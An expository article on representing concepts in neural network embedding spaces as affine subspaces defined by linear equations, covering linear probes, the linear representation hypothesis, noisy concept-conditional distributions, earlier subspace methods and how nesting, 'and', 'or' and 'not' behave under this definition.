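# Representing Concepts as Affine Subspaces Defined by Linear Equations in Neural Network Embedding Spaces

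## Embedding spaces, affine subspaces and linear probes

A neural network represents each input as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. One way to define a concept inside the network is to give linear equations that the vectors of all its instances satisfy. For example, if each tile is represented by the vector (width, height, thickness), the square tiles are those for which width − height = 0, whatever their size or thickness.

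The solutions of such equations form a flat set called an *affine subspace*, in this case a plane in the three-dimensional space of tiles. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of defining a network's concepts this way in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*. They wanted a geometric notion of a concept that did not require recovering the true causal factors behind the data. The tile shop chose its coordinates and knows what each one means, but a network's coordinates come from training, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things. An equation for a concept in a network will therefore usually combine many coordinates.

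### How a network turns inputs into vectors

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an ID number between 1 and V, the size of the vocabulary. The ID selects one row of a table with V rows and d columns (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025), and that row is the token's *input embedding*. Training sets the entries of the table along with the model's other weights. The dimension of the model's vectors, d, is 4,096 in Gaperon, the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines.

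A lookup does not depend on context, so "bank" starts from the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The model's layers supply the context. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes, each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position in the text. The attention block adds information from other positions, and the feed-forward block adds a non-linear function of the vector at that position alone. The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer and one position is an *internal activation*. Because the layers only add to the vector, its dimension stays at d throughout, though what it encodes can change considerably.

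In models that generate text from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the whole text, so researchers commonly use its vector to represent the entire context.

A second table comes in at the end. The model normalises the last layer's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, again with V rows and d columns, to get one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which yields the probabilities of the next token; *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Each row of the matrix is the *unembedding vector* of one token, or in the words of *Prometheus Mind* (2026), the "direction" that produces it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis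 and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final vector of a context x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a word y, so that

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

The term *embedding space* covers any space of vectors in which a network represents its inputs or words. Park and colleagues, for example, call λ(x) an "embedding vector", although the model computes it after reading the context rather than looking it up at the start. A claim about an embedding space is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which space is meant. A regularity among unembedding vectors, which are fixed once training ends, may not hold among the activations of a middle layer.

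The layers of image networks also produce vectors, even though these networks have no vocabulary. The version of ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio studied in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) takes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The last block outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, and pooling over the grid gives a single vector of length 2,048.

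### Hyperplanes, rank and the two descriptions of an affine subspace

The *inner product* of two d-dimensional vectors a and x is the sum of the products of their coordinates, aᵀx = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d. It is zero when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). For a non-zero vector a and a number b, the points x with aᵀx = b form a *hyperplane*, an affine subspace of dimension d − 1. In three dimensions this is an ordinary plane. The vector a is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and changing b shifts the hyperplane parallel to itself. Multiplying a and b by the same non-zero number gives the same hyperplane, so a hyperplane determines its equation only up to a multiple.

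Several equations can be written as Ax = b, where the rows of the matrix A are the coefficient vectors and the entries of the vector b are the right-hand sides. A solution lies on all the hyperplanes. The solution set is either empty or an affine subspace of dimension d − rank(A) (Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, 2019, *Mathematics for Machine Learning*). The *rank* of A is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

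The linear combinations of the rows of A form its *row space*, whose dimension is the rank of A. Suppose the tile shop wants square tiles one centimetre thick and writes width − height = 0 and thickness = 1. It could replace the second equation with width − height + thickness = 1 and still pick out the same tiles. This changes the matrix but not its row space or the set of solutions. So when someone estimates the equations of a concept, the row space matters more than the particular rows, which are one of many sets that would work equally well.

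An example from Georgia Tech's *Solution Sets*, a set of lecture slides, has two equations in three unknowns:

x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ = 1

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ = −2

The second is the first multiplied by −2. It adds no information, and the rank is 1. (With 5 on the right-hand side of the second equation, no point would satisfy both.) To get from the equation to the points of the plane, solve for one coordinate, x₁ = 1 + x₂ − 2x₃, and let the other two take any value. In vector form this reads

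x = (1, 0, 0) + x₂(1, 1, 0) + x₃(−2, 0, 1).

The point (1, 0, 0) lies on the plane and serves as the *offset*. The other two vectors are free directions, along which a point can move any distance without leaving the plane.

We can also recover the equation from the offset and the two free directions. A vector a orthogonal to both directions must satisfy a₁ + a₂ = 0 and −2a₁ + a₃ = 0, so it is a multiple of (1, −1, 2). The inner product of (1, −1, 2) with the offset is 1, which is the right-hand side of the original equation.

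Any affine subspace can be written either as the set of solutions to Ax = b or as the set of points x = Lq + c, where the columns of L are independent free directions, q holds the coordinates along them and c is the offset. The two forms describe the same set when AL = 0, Ac = b and L has d − rank(A) columns. The first two conditions ensure that every point Lq + c satisfies the equations, because A(Lq + c) = 0 + b, and the third ensures that no solution is missing. The free directions span the *null space* of A, which contains every vector that A sends to zero. By the rank–nullity theorem, the rank of A and the dimension of its null space add up to d. For the plane above, the rank is 1 and the null space has dimension 2, so d = 3.

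The *constraint rank* is rank(A), the number of independent equations, and the *subspace dimension* is d − rank(A), the number of free directions. The difference matters little in three dimensions, but when d = 4,096, a concept with one equation has 4,095 free directions, and a ten-dimensional subspace takes 4,086 equations to define. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, instead uses "rank" for the number of free directions. It also writes the subspace as Lq + b, where b is the offset rather than the *valuation*, the value that the equations assign in Ax = b.

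Appapogu and colleagues require the columns of L to be orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For the plane above, the columns could be (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. Any point in the subspace can be the offset, and their affine methods use the mean of the concept's examples. If the examples satisfy Ax = b, so does their mean, because averaging the equations over the examples leaves b unchanged. A subspace with zero offset passes through the origin and is *linear* in the strict sense. Deisenroth and colleagues remark that machine learning writers do not always distinguish "linear" from "affine".

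A language model's probabilities depend on its context vectors λ(x) and unembedding vectors γ(y) only through the products λ(x)ᵀγ(y). Park and colleagues point out that multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix M, and every context vector by the inverse transpose of M, leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective therefore does not determine the angles between vectors. Two directions that are orthogonal in one set of coordinates can be 110 degrees apart in another that gives the same probabilities. Constraint rank, however, is the same in all such coordinates. If x′ = Mx, then Ax = b becomes (AM⁻¹)x′ = b, and AM⁻¹ has the same rank as A.

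### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier, or a linear regression for numerical properties, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's vectors. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, compared probes to thermometers because researchers can place them at many points in a network and take measurements without disturbing it.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the trained network and record the vector h that each example produces at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight matrix W and a bias vector β so that softmax(Wh + β) puts a high probability on the correct label, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The fit minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability. This problem is convex, so no local minimum is worse than the global one, and two people with the same vectors and labels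 should arrive at the same loss.

With two labels, "yes" and "no", the probe reduces to a single weight vector w, the difference between the two rows of W, and a single bias. It predicts "yes" wherever wᵀh plus the bias is positive. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane with the two classes on opposite sides, whereas a defining equation puts the instances on the hyperplane itself.

The first layers of Inception v3, another image network, have a few million features each, and a probe with that many weights may overfit by memorising its training labels. Alain and Bengio therefore prefer to judge probes by their loss on held-out examples, and they reduce the number of features by pooling or by keeping a random subset.

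A good score also does not mean that the layer has added information. A layer can only preserve or lose information about the input, but it can change how easily a linear function extracts that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump holds more information, but a person who has to decide whether to run cannot use it.

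A probe can also learn concepts that are correlated with its target in the training set. Park and colleagues note that if the French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could include maleness in its direction.

Text also has many tokens, each with its own vector, while the label often applies to the whole text. The simplest baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's Gemini models, takes the inner product of w with each token's vector and averages the results. Because the inner product is linear, this gives the same result as applying the probe once to the average vector.

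### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode human-understandable concepts as directions or linear subspaces. Park and colleagues found at least three readings of it in use. On the subspace reading, the differences between paired words, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along one line through the origin, and that line represents the concept male/female. On the measurement reading, a concept is linear if a linear probe can recover its probability from the vector, for example the probability that the output will be in French. On the intervention reading, a concept is linear if adding a suitable vector to the model's representation changes that concept and leaves others alone, for example by switching the output from English to French without changing its meaning. Changing a model's output by altering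 its internal vectors while it runs is called *steering*.

For language models, part of the connection between word differences and linear probes follows from the softmax formula. Given that the next word is either "queen" or "king", the log-odds of "queen" are λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")). If all such word differences point in the same direction g, then g is a probe direction for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

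The vector to add for steering is a different object from g because it belongs to the space of context vectors. Park and colleagues show that it must have a positive inner product with g and a zero inner product with the corresponding direction of every concept that can vary independently of male/female, such as English/French. In the model's ordinary coordinates, it need not be parallel to g. The statement that a concept "has a direction" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to g or to the steering vector.

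*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues criticize earlier work for not consistently treating the hypothesis as falsifiable. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only when researchers carefully specify the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the test dataset.

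## Defining a concept by linear equations

Lee, Canby and colleagues want every claim of linearity to include a definition of the feature. Rajendran and colleagues offer a definition general enough to cover both a shade of red and a category of animals. It consists of a matrix A, which specifies the quantities to measure, and a vector b, which gives their values.

### Concepts, valuations and atomic concepts

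The definition assumes that data X, such as photographs, are generated as X = f(Z), where Z is a vector of *latent* variables, which we don't observe directly. The function f must be differentiable and *injective*, meaning that two different vectors never produce the same photograph, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily non-linear. Because f is injective, each photograph corresponds to a single vector, Z = f⁻¹(X). Like f⁻¹, a neural network that computes embeddings maps inputs to vectors. When we apply the definition to a trained network, its embedding space takes the place of the latent space.

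A *concept* is a linear map A on the latent space, and a *valuation* is a vector b with one entry for each row of A. An input X with latent vector Z satisfies the concept with valuation b when AZ = b.

This use of "concept" differs a little from the everyday one. Redness is a concept, and "dark red" is redness with a particular valuation. In the tile shop, width − height is a concept, with valuation 0 for square tiles and 5 for tiles five centimetres wider than they are high. People also use "concept" for the set of solutions at one valuation, as in "the concept mammal", and it is usually clear which they mean.

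An *atomic concept*, or atom, has a single row a, so its equation is aᵀZ = b. The standard example of Rajendran and colleagues is redness, where aᵀZ measures the redness of the object with vector Z, and b is the intensity. Their example of a larger concept, "small dark red objects", has two rows, one measuring redness, with a high value, and one measuring size, with a low value. The equations fix an exact redness and size, whereas the English word "small" covers a range of sizes.

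Rajendran and colleagues call the number of rows the "dimension" of the concept. If the rows are independent, this number equals the constraint rank, so a concept of "dimension" 2 has a solution set of dimension d − 2.

The solution set is flat only in the latent space. Because the function f is non-linear, the photographs of dark red objects can form a very curved set in pixel space. For example, averaging two photographs of red cars produces a double exposure, not a photograph of a third car.

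Because f can be chosen so freely, the definition alone is not an empirical claim. For almost any smoothly varying property of photographs, one could choose latent variables that include the property as a coordinate, which would make the concept linear by construction. To test whether a concept is linear, one has to fix Z first, for instance as the vectors at one layer of a trained network, and then check whether the concept's instances satisfy a common set of linear equations in Z.

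### A toy example: animals, mammals and birds

In an embedding space with four coordinates, a vector might represent an animal exactly when x₁ + x₂ = 2. Mammals would also satisfy x₁ − x₂ = 0, and birds would also satisfy x₁ − x₂ = 2. The coordinates x₃ and x₄ appear in none of these equations, so they can encode other properties, such as size and habitat.

| Concept | Equations | Solutions | Constraint rank | Subspace dimension |
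|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | x₁ + x₂ = 2 | (t, 2 − t, x₃, x₄) | 1 | 3 |
| Mammal | x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ − x₂ = 0 | (1, 1, x₃, x₄) | 2 | 2 |
| Bird | x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ − x₂ = 2 | (2, 0, x₃, x₄) | 2 | 2 |

Mammal and bird have the same matrix A, with rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), but different valuations, b = (2, 0) for mammals and b = (2, 2) for birds. By the definition, they are two values of one concept, which we might call "kind of animal".

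Two valuations of the same A always give parallel subspaces that never meet. Adding (1, −1, 0, 0) to any mammal gives a bird with the same x₃ and x₄, so a dog at (1, 1, 3, 0) corresponds to the bird at (2, 0, 3, 0). The mammal and bird planes lie inside the animal hyperplane, the smallest affine subspace that contains them both. The mammal equation x₁ − x₂ = 0 must be combined with the animal equation, because a lamp at (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1) also satisfies x₁ − x₂ = 0.

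The animal hyperplane also allows valuations that have no name. For example, the vectors with x₁ − x₂ = 1 are halfway between mammals and birds. Intermediate values make sense for redness, but it is hard to say what they would mean here. If fish had the value −2, mammals would be exactly between fish and birds, for no biological reason. A third row in A would remove this forced ordering but add another equation. The definition allows either choice. In one experiment, Rajendran and colleagues treat shape as a single atomic concept, with cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids at different values along it.

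### Why the definition needs noise

To estimate a concept, researchers need examples of it. Suppose they have a large collection of photographs whose latent vectors have probability density p, which Rajendran and colleagues call the *base distribution*. Keeping only the photographs with AZ = b would, with probability one, leave none, because an affine subspace of lower dimension has probability zero under any density, just as a line has no area.

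One can still try to define the distribution of examples as a limit, by accepting vectors close to the subspace and then shrinking the tolerance, but the result may depend on how closeness is measured, even though the subspace is the same. Suppose the widths and heights of tiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 metre. If the shop keeps the tiles with |width − height| < ε, then as ε goes to zero, the distribution of side lengths becomes uniform, with an average of half a metre. If it instead keeps the tiles with |width/height − 1| < ε, the allowed difference between width and height grows with the tile, so larger tiles are more likely to be kept and the average side tends to two-thirds of a metre.

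A tolerance on the linear equations avoids this ambiguity because it has the same width everywhere along the subspace. Rajendran and colleagues also avoid conditioning exactly because learned representations are noisy, and because they want to describe how people really collect data. A person who sorts photographs by colour, for example, judges each one imperfectly.

They therefore assume that the collector sees aᵀz + ε instead of aᵀz. The error ε is independent of z and has a symmetric density q. The collector keeps the examples for which this noisy reading equals b. By Bayes' theorem, the density of the examples is proportional to p(z) times the density of the reading b given z, which is q(b − aᵀz). With several equations this becomes the *concept conditional distribution*:

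p_C(z) ∝ p(z) ∏ₖ q((Az − b)ₖ).

The factor p(z) measures how common the vector z was in the original collection. The number (Az − b)ₖ is the amount by which z violates the k-th equation, which is zero for a perfect instance. The density q turns that violation into a weight. The weights multiply because the errors in different equations are independent, so a vector that badly violates one equation gets a low weight even if it satisfies all the others. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its integral over all z to make the total probability 1.

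Rajendran and colleagues take q to be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in their main theorem, which concerns when data determine the concepts. Violating an equation by σ then multiplies the weight by about 0.61 relative to a perfect instance. The factor is about 0.14 for a violation of 2σ and 0.01 for 3σ. In the toy example with σ = 0.1, a vector with x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 1 violates both mammal equations by 0.1, so its weight is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 0.37. Its weight as a bird is practically zero because it violates the second bird equation by 1.9.

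The formula also describes a random filter that draws vectors from p and keeps each one with probability proportional to its weight. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), therefore calls the result a resampled distribution.

Noise of this kind moves the average of the examples off the subspace. Suppose a has length 1 and aᵀz has a standard normal distribution in the original collection. With b = 2 and σ = 0.5, the average of aᵀz over the selected examples is 2/(1 + σ²) = 1.6. Vectors with values below 2 are more common than those with values above it, so more of the collector's mistakes come from below. An offset computed as the mean of these values would be wrong by 0.4, however many examples there were.

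The weights depend on z only through Az. Among vectors with the same Az, the filter keeps the original proportions, so any correlation between the concept and the free directions carries over to the examples. If most of the dark red objects in the collection are cherries, most of the selected photographs will show cherries, and the dataset for "dark red" may in effect also be a dataset for "cherry". An *intervention*, the usual tool of causal representation learning, would instead set the colour of every object to dark red without changing what the objects are. Rajendran and colleagues prefer conditioning because conditional data are often easier to get. For example, nobody can intervene cleanly on a psychological trait, but researchers can select people who have it.

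Hinton and Teh (2013), in *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied*, use a very similar product. They model a dataset by a set of linear constraints and make the probability of a vector proportional to the product of the probabilities of its violations. They learn the constraints without labels and apply them directly to the data, such as the pixels of an image. Their product has no factor p(z), so a single constraint leaves the vector unlimited along the d − 1 free directions and does not give a proper probability distribution. In the formula of Rajendran and colleagues, p(z) limits the vector along these directions, so one equation is enough.

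Hinton and Teh also found that the choice of q matters. They preferred a heavy-tailed density, proportional to 1/(1 + kv²) for a violation v, because they expected real constraints to hold most of the time and occasionally fail badly. With k = 1, a violation of 5 multiplies the weight by 1/26. A normal density with σ = 1 would multiply it by about 1/270,000, so a few exceptions could shift the constraint away from the examples that obey it. On synthetic images of straight edges, the heavy-tailed density led to striped filters whose output was close to zero except for edges in nearly the same orientation as the stripes. The squared penalty corresponding to a normal density gave circularly symmetric filters instead. The same consideration applies to the equations of a concept when its category has atypical members, such as penguins among birds or bats among mammals.

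### Which parts of A and b are conventional

Different sets of equations can have the same solutions. In the toy example, taking half the sum and half the difference of the two mammal equations gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Doing the same for birds gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The new equations work just as well as the originals, but neither is the equation for "animal". We can still recover that equation, because it is the only combination of the new ones, up to scaling, that has the same right-hand side for mammals and birds.

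Rajendran and colleagues mention that multiplying A by its pseudo-inverse A⁺ removes this freedom. The product A⁺A is the orthogonal projector onto the row space of A, so it is the same for every choice of independent rows that span that space. For both mammals and birds, it keeps x₁ and x₂ and sets x₃ and x₄ to zero. The right-hand side becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) for mammals and (2, 0, 0, 0) for birds, which is the point on each plane nearest to the origin. The paper keeps the general form of A because it better suits the embeddings of real models.

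*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for regression tasks whose coefficient vectors all lie in one r-dimensional subspace. The coefficients of task t are Uβₜ, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. Rotating the basis and applying the opposite rotation to βₜ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine the basis. The data can determine the subspace if the tasks are varied enough to span it.

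Sets of equations with the same solutions can give different noisy distributions. The vector with x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 1 had a weight of 0.37 under the original mammal equations. Under the equivalent equations x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, with the same σ, it violates only the first, and its weight is 0.61. The weights differ because the original rows are longer by a factor of √2. Multiplying a row and its value by 2 is equivalent to halving the noise in that equation. When q is normal, rotating the rows among themselves makes no difference, so a single dataset cannot identify the atomic concepts, although several datasets that condition on different sets of atoms sometimes can.

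As with context vectors and unembedding vectors, a linear change of coordinates in the latent space is harmless, so the angle between the row for redness and the row for size is also meaningless.

The origin can also move. If Z′ = Z + w, the equation AZ = b becomes AZ′ = b + Aw. Moving the origin of the toy space to (1, 1, 0, 0) turns the animal equation into x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the valuations of mammal and bird into (0, 0) and (0, 2). Of the two planes, only the mammal plane now passes through the origin. A particular network has an origin, but the value 0 has no special meaning unless something about that network gives it one.

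The values of an atomic concept therefore resemble temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Rajendran and colleagues treat two descriptions as equivalent if they agree after reordering the atoms, rescaling each by a positive or negative factor, and shifting the origin. These changes preserve relative position. For example, 20 °C is halfway between 10 °C and 30 °C, and the equivalent 68 °F is halfway between 50 °F and 86 °F. Similarly, if fish had the value −2, mammals would be halfway between fish and birds on every scale. The changes also preserve the constraint rank, the set of inputs that satisfy a concept, and the inclusion of one concept in another.

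### Earlier models of categories as subspaces

Reasoning about categories with subspaces is much older than neural networks. According to *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Grassmann described the basic operations on subspaces in the 1860s, including intersection and the orthogonal complement, and Birkhoff and von Neumann built a logic on them in the 1930s. Intersection corresponds to "and", so the animal equation and x₁ − x₂ = 0 together define "mammal". The orthogonal complement corresponds to "not". A search engine can search for the clothing sense of "suit" by projecting the word's vector onto the subspace orthogonal to "lawsuit".

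Pattern recognition took up the idea around 1970, when Watanabe and Iijima independently developed what Fukui (2020), in *Subspace Methods*, describes as one of the field's most useful techniques. The *subspace method* represents an image as a vector of pixels and fits a separate subspace to each class, for example to each handwritten character. The basis vectors φᵢ are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix ∑xxᵀ, summed over the training images x of the class. A new image p goes to the class with the largest value of

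∑ᵢ (pᵀφᵢ)² / ‖p‖²,

the squared cosine of the angle between p and the subspace. Japanese companies used the method to read Chinese characters. Its subspaces all pass through the origin, so every class has b = 0 but its own A. This is the reverse of the mammal and bird example, in which the classes share A and differ in b.

Chemists use a related method that includes an offset. In *soft independent modelling of class analogy* (SIMCA), as IUPAC describes it, each class gets its own principal-component analysis, and an unknown sample is assigned to the class that leaves the smallest residual variance. Analysts usually subtract each class's mean first, which makes the models affine subspaces. The residual then measures how far the sample is from satisfying the class's equations.

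In the Princeton undergraduate thesis *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, Lee (2015) proposed that the vectors for words in a category lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The vectors had 300 dimensions and came from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia. Lee randomly split the words of a category, such as countries, into training and held-out sets, computed an orthonormal basis from the training vectors by singular value decomposition, and measured the fraction of the held-out vectors' length that fell inside the subspace. Over 50 random splits, a single direction captured between 0.42 and 0.67 of the length on average, depending on the category or relation, and further directions added relatively little.

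A random direction in 300 dimensions would capture about 0.05 of a vector's length, so the first direction, which captures 0.42 to 0.67, clearly carries information about the category. But this is only about 18 to 45 per cent of the squared length, and the rest lies in other directions. The subspaces also pass through the origin, as in the method of Watanabe and Iijima. The inner products of the held-out words with the first direction all had the same sign, and Lee called this direction the "defining" vector of the category. For an atomic concept in the later sense, these inner products would have to be equal.

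*Entity Embeddings with Conceptual Subspaces as a Basis for Plausible Reasoning* (Jameel and Schockaert, 2016) came closer to the affine definition. It drew on the theory of conceptual spaces, in which entities are points, natural properties are convex regions and dimensions represent salient features. Its model learns 300-dimensional vectors for about 1.3 million entities from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, and training pushes all entities of the same type into a common subspace.

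The model learns 301 points for each type and penalises entities of that type for lying far from every weighted average of these points. This penalty alone would barely constrain the entities, since 301 points in general position span the whole space. Jameel and Schockaert therefore subtract the first point from the others, put the differences in a matrix and penalise the sum of its singular values, a standard substitute for its rank. The first point acts as an offset, and the differences give the directions in which entities can vary. A subtype can have a smaller subspace within that of its supertype, like humans within living things and mammals within animals in the toy example.

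The penalty left 288 dimensions for humans, 136 for houses, 121 for railway stations and 2 for candy, so a human satisfies only 12 equations and a piece of candy satisfies 298. Some of this reflects the number of examples, because there were 191,211 humans but only 10 kinds of candy, and ten points can span at most nine dimensions. But houses needed more dimensions than railway stations even though there were fewer of them, which Jameel and Schockaert attribute to the greater diversity of houses.

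The subspaces also made the vectors somewhat more useful. One test ranked entities by a numerical attribute, such as a country's population, along a direction learned from other entities of the same type. The full model's rankings had a correlation of 0.319 with the true ones, compared with 0.266 without the subspaces for types and 0.254 for a version trained on text alone. However, this embedding was designed to contain subspaces. A language model trained only to predict the next token has no penalty that encourages them, so if its categories lie in subspaces, there must be some other reason.

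## The rank of the equations as a measure of specificity

Each equation that does not follow from the others removes one free direction, so a concept with a higher constraint rank leaves its instances fewer ways to differ. The constraint rank can therefore be read as a measure of specificity, although this reading is an inference from the definition of Rajendran and colleagues. In the embedding of Jameel and Schockaert, a piece of candy satisfies many more equations than a human does, which would suggest that candy is the more specific concept.

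Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole's 1662 logic textbook helped popularise the principle that a definition with more qualifications covers fewer things. When concepts are affine subspaces and one lies inside the other, a version of this principle can be proved, namely that the equations of the narrower concept have the higher rank. For other pairs of concepts, comparing ranks can mislead.

### Nested concepts

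In the toy example, every mammal is an animal because the mammal equations include the animal equation, x₁ + x₂ = 2. More generally, one concept lies inside another exactly when the equations of the wider concept follow from those of the narrower one.

To prove this, let the narrower concept be A₁x = b₁ and the wider one A₂x = b₂, and assume that each has at least one solution. "Follow from" means that each equation of the wider concept is a linear combination of the narrower concept's equations, so A₂ = KA₁ and b₂ = Kb₁ for some matrix K. Then any x with A₁x = b₁ also satisfies A₂x = KA₁x = Kb₁ = b₂, so it belongs to the wider concept.

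Conversely, suppose that every solution of the narrower system solves the wider one. Take a solution x₀ of the narrower system and any free direction v, so that A₁v = 0. Both x₀ and x₀ + v solve the narrower system, so they also solve the wider one. Subtracting A₂x₀ = b₂ from A₂(x₀ + v) = b₂ leaves A₂v = 0. The rows of A₂ are therefore orthogonal to the null space of A₁. Only vectors in the row space of A₁ have this property, so each row of A₂ is a linear combination of the rows of A₁, and A₂ = KA₁ for some matrix K. The right-hand sides match because b₂ = A₂x₀ = KA₁x₀ = Kb₁.

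The row space of A₂ thus lies inside that of A₁, so rank(A₂) is at most rank(A₁). If the ranks are equal, the row spaces coincide, and because the systems share the solution x₀, they have the same solution set and the two concepts are the same. A concept strictly inside another therefore has a higher constraint rank.

The rule does not depend on how the equations are written. If mammals are defined by x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the matrix K = (1, 1) adds the two equations and recovers the animal equation. But a concept with a higher rank is not necessarily included in one with a lower rank. The equation x₃ = 3, which might pick out everything of a certain size, has rank 1 and mammal has rank 2, yet many mammals are other sizes.

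In a chain of nested concepts, the rank must rise at every step, from 0 for the whole space to d for a single point, so the chain has at most d + 1 members. With four coordinates, the maximum is five, as in "anything, animal, mammal, mammal of size 3, mammal of size 3 in a particular habitat." Language models have thousands of coordinates, so this limit is not a practical constraint.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, work out how many dimensions a whole hierarchy needs. In their ideal hierarchy, the step from a parent category to a child is orthogonal to the parent's vector, so that making a category more specific does not change what it inherits. If the parent's vector is a, a child x must satisfy aᵀ(x − a) = 0, or aᵀx = ‖a‖². This equation defines a hyperplane whose valuation is the squared length of a.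 The animal equation has this form, with a = (1, 1, 0, 0).

A child must satisfy one such equation for each of its ancestors. A child whose parent is at depth l, with the root at depth 0, therefore has l + 1 equations, which leave d − l − 1 dimensions if the ancestors' vectors are linearly independent. Nguyen and colleagues also want the n children of a parent to be equally far from one another, which takes n − 1 dimensions. For a hierarchy with L levels below the root, the deepest parent therefore requires d ≥ L + n − 1. They treat WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, as having 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent. It would need 38 dimensions, and CLIP, the image-and-text model they use, has 768. The equations in this construction apply to one vector per category, so they don't show whether individual photographs of cats satisfy them.

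*What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (Emerson, 2020) argues for representing words as regions of space, and affine subspaces are one way to do this. "Dog" is then a kind of "animal" when the dog region lies inside the animal region. Probability distributions make this harder because, as Emerson points out, a distribution for "animal" has to spread its probability over more of the space. A dog can therefore have a lower density as an animal than as a dog, even though it is fully both.

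The noisy distributions of Rajendran and colleagues have the same problem once they are normalized. The unnormalized weights don't have it if the animal equation is one of the mammal equations, because the mammal weight is then the animal weight multiplied by a factor of at most 1. For example, the vector with x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 1 has a weight of 0.61 as an animal and 0.37 as a mammal.

### "And", "or" and "not"

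Combining two concepts with "and" means stacking their equations. The rank of the stacked equations is the sum of the two ranks minus the dimension of the intersection of their row spaces. "Mammal of size 3" has rank 2 + 1 = 3, but "mammal and animal" still has rank 2, because the mammal equations already imply the animal equation. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* avoids such overlaps between atoms by taking the rows of all concepts from one list of linearly independent atoms, so the constraint rank of a concept is the number of atoms it uses.

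The equations for "mammal and bird" require x₁ − x₂ to be both 0 and 2, so they have no solution. The stacked matrix A still has rank 2, like each of its parts. Detecting the contradiction requires appending b to A as an extra column. This raises the rank to 3, and a system has a solution only if A and the enlarged matrix have the same rank. The rank of A should therefore be read as a measure of specificity only when the system has a solution.

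"Or" is harder to represent, because the mammals and birds together form two parallel planes, whose union is not an affine subspace. Their *affine hull*, the smallest affine subspace that contains both, is the animal hyperplane, because the animal equation is the only one they share. The hull also contains points of the form (1.5, 0.5, x₃, x₄), which are neither mammals nor birds.

Any two concepts have this problem unless one contains the other. If a point p belongs only to one concept and a point q only to the other, the line through p and q meets each subspace just once, because an affine subspace that contains two points of a line contains the whole line. The other points on the line are in neither concept, but every affine subspace that contains p and q also contains them.

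Whether these extra points do any harm depends on the concept. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a town that is "70 or 80 miles" away, with buses at "9am or 11am". A distance of 74 miles fits the description, but nobody would expect a bus at 10. Similarly, we would expect a color between two shades of red to be red, but we wouldn't expect every point between two kinds of animal to be a kind of animal.

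With more than two categories, the results can be absurd. If fish have x₁ − x₂ = −2, the hull of fish and birds is again the whole animal hyperplane, so every mammal counts as "a fish or a bird". In ordinary logic, "a mammal that is a fish or a bird" is equivalent to "a mammal and a fish, or a mammal and a bird". Here the first phrase covers all mammals, while the second covers nothing. Bankova, Coecke and colleagues (2016) note in *Graded Entailment for Compositional Distributional Semantics* that this rule, the distributive law, does not hold in general in Birkhoff and von Neumann's subspace logic.

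Building a category as the hull of its examples also makes it grow too fast. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* warns that in an n-dimensional space, n vectors that differ very slightly nearly always span the whole space. An affine hull needs n + 1 points to do the same. So with 4,097 slightly noisy vectors for animals in a space of 4,096 dimensions, usually no linear equation would hold exactly for all of them.

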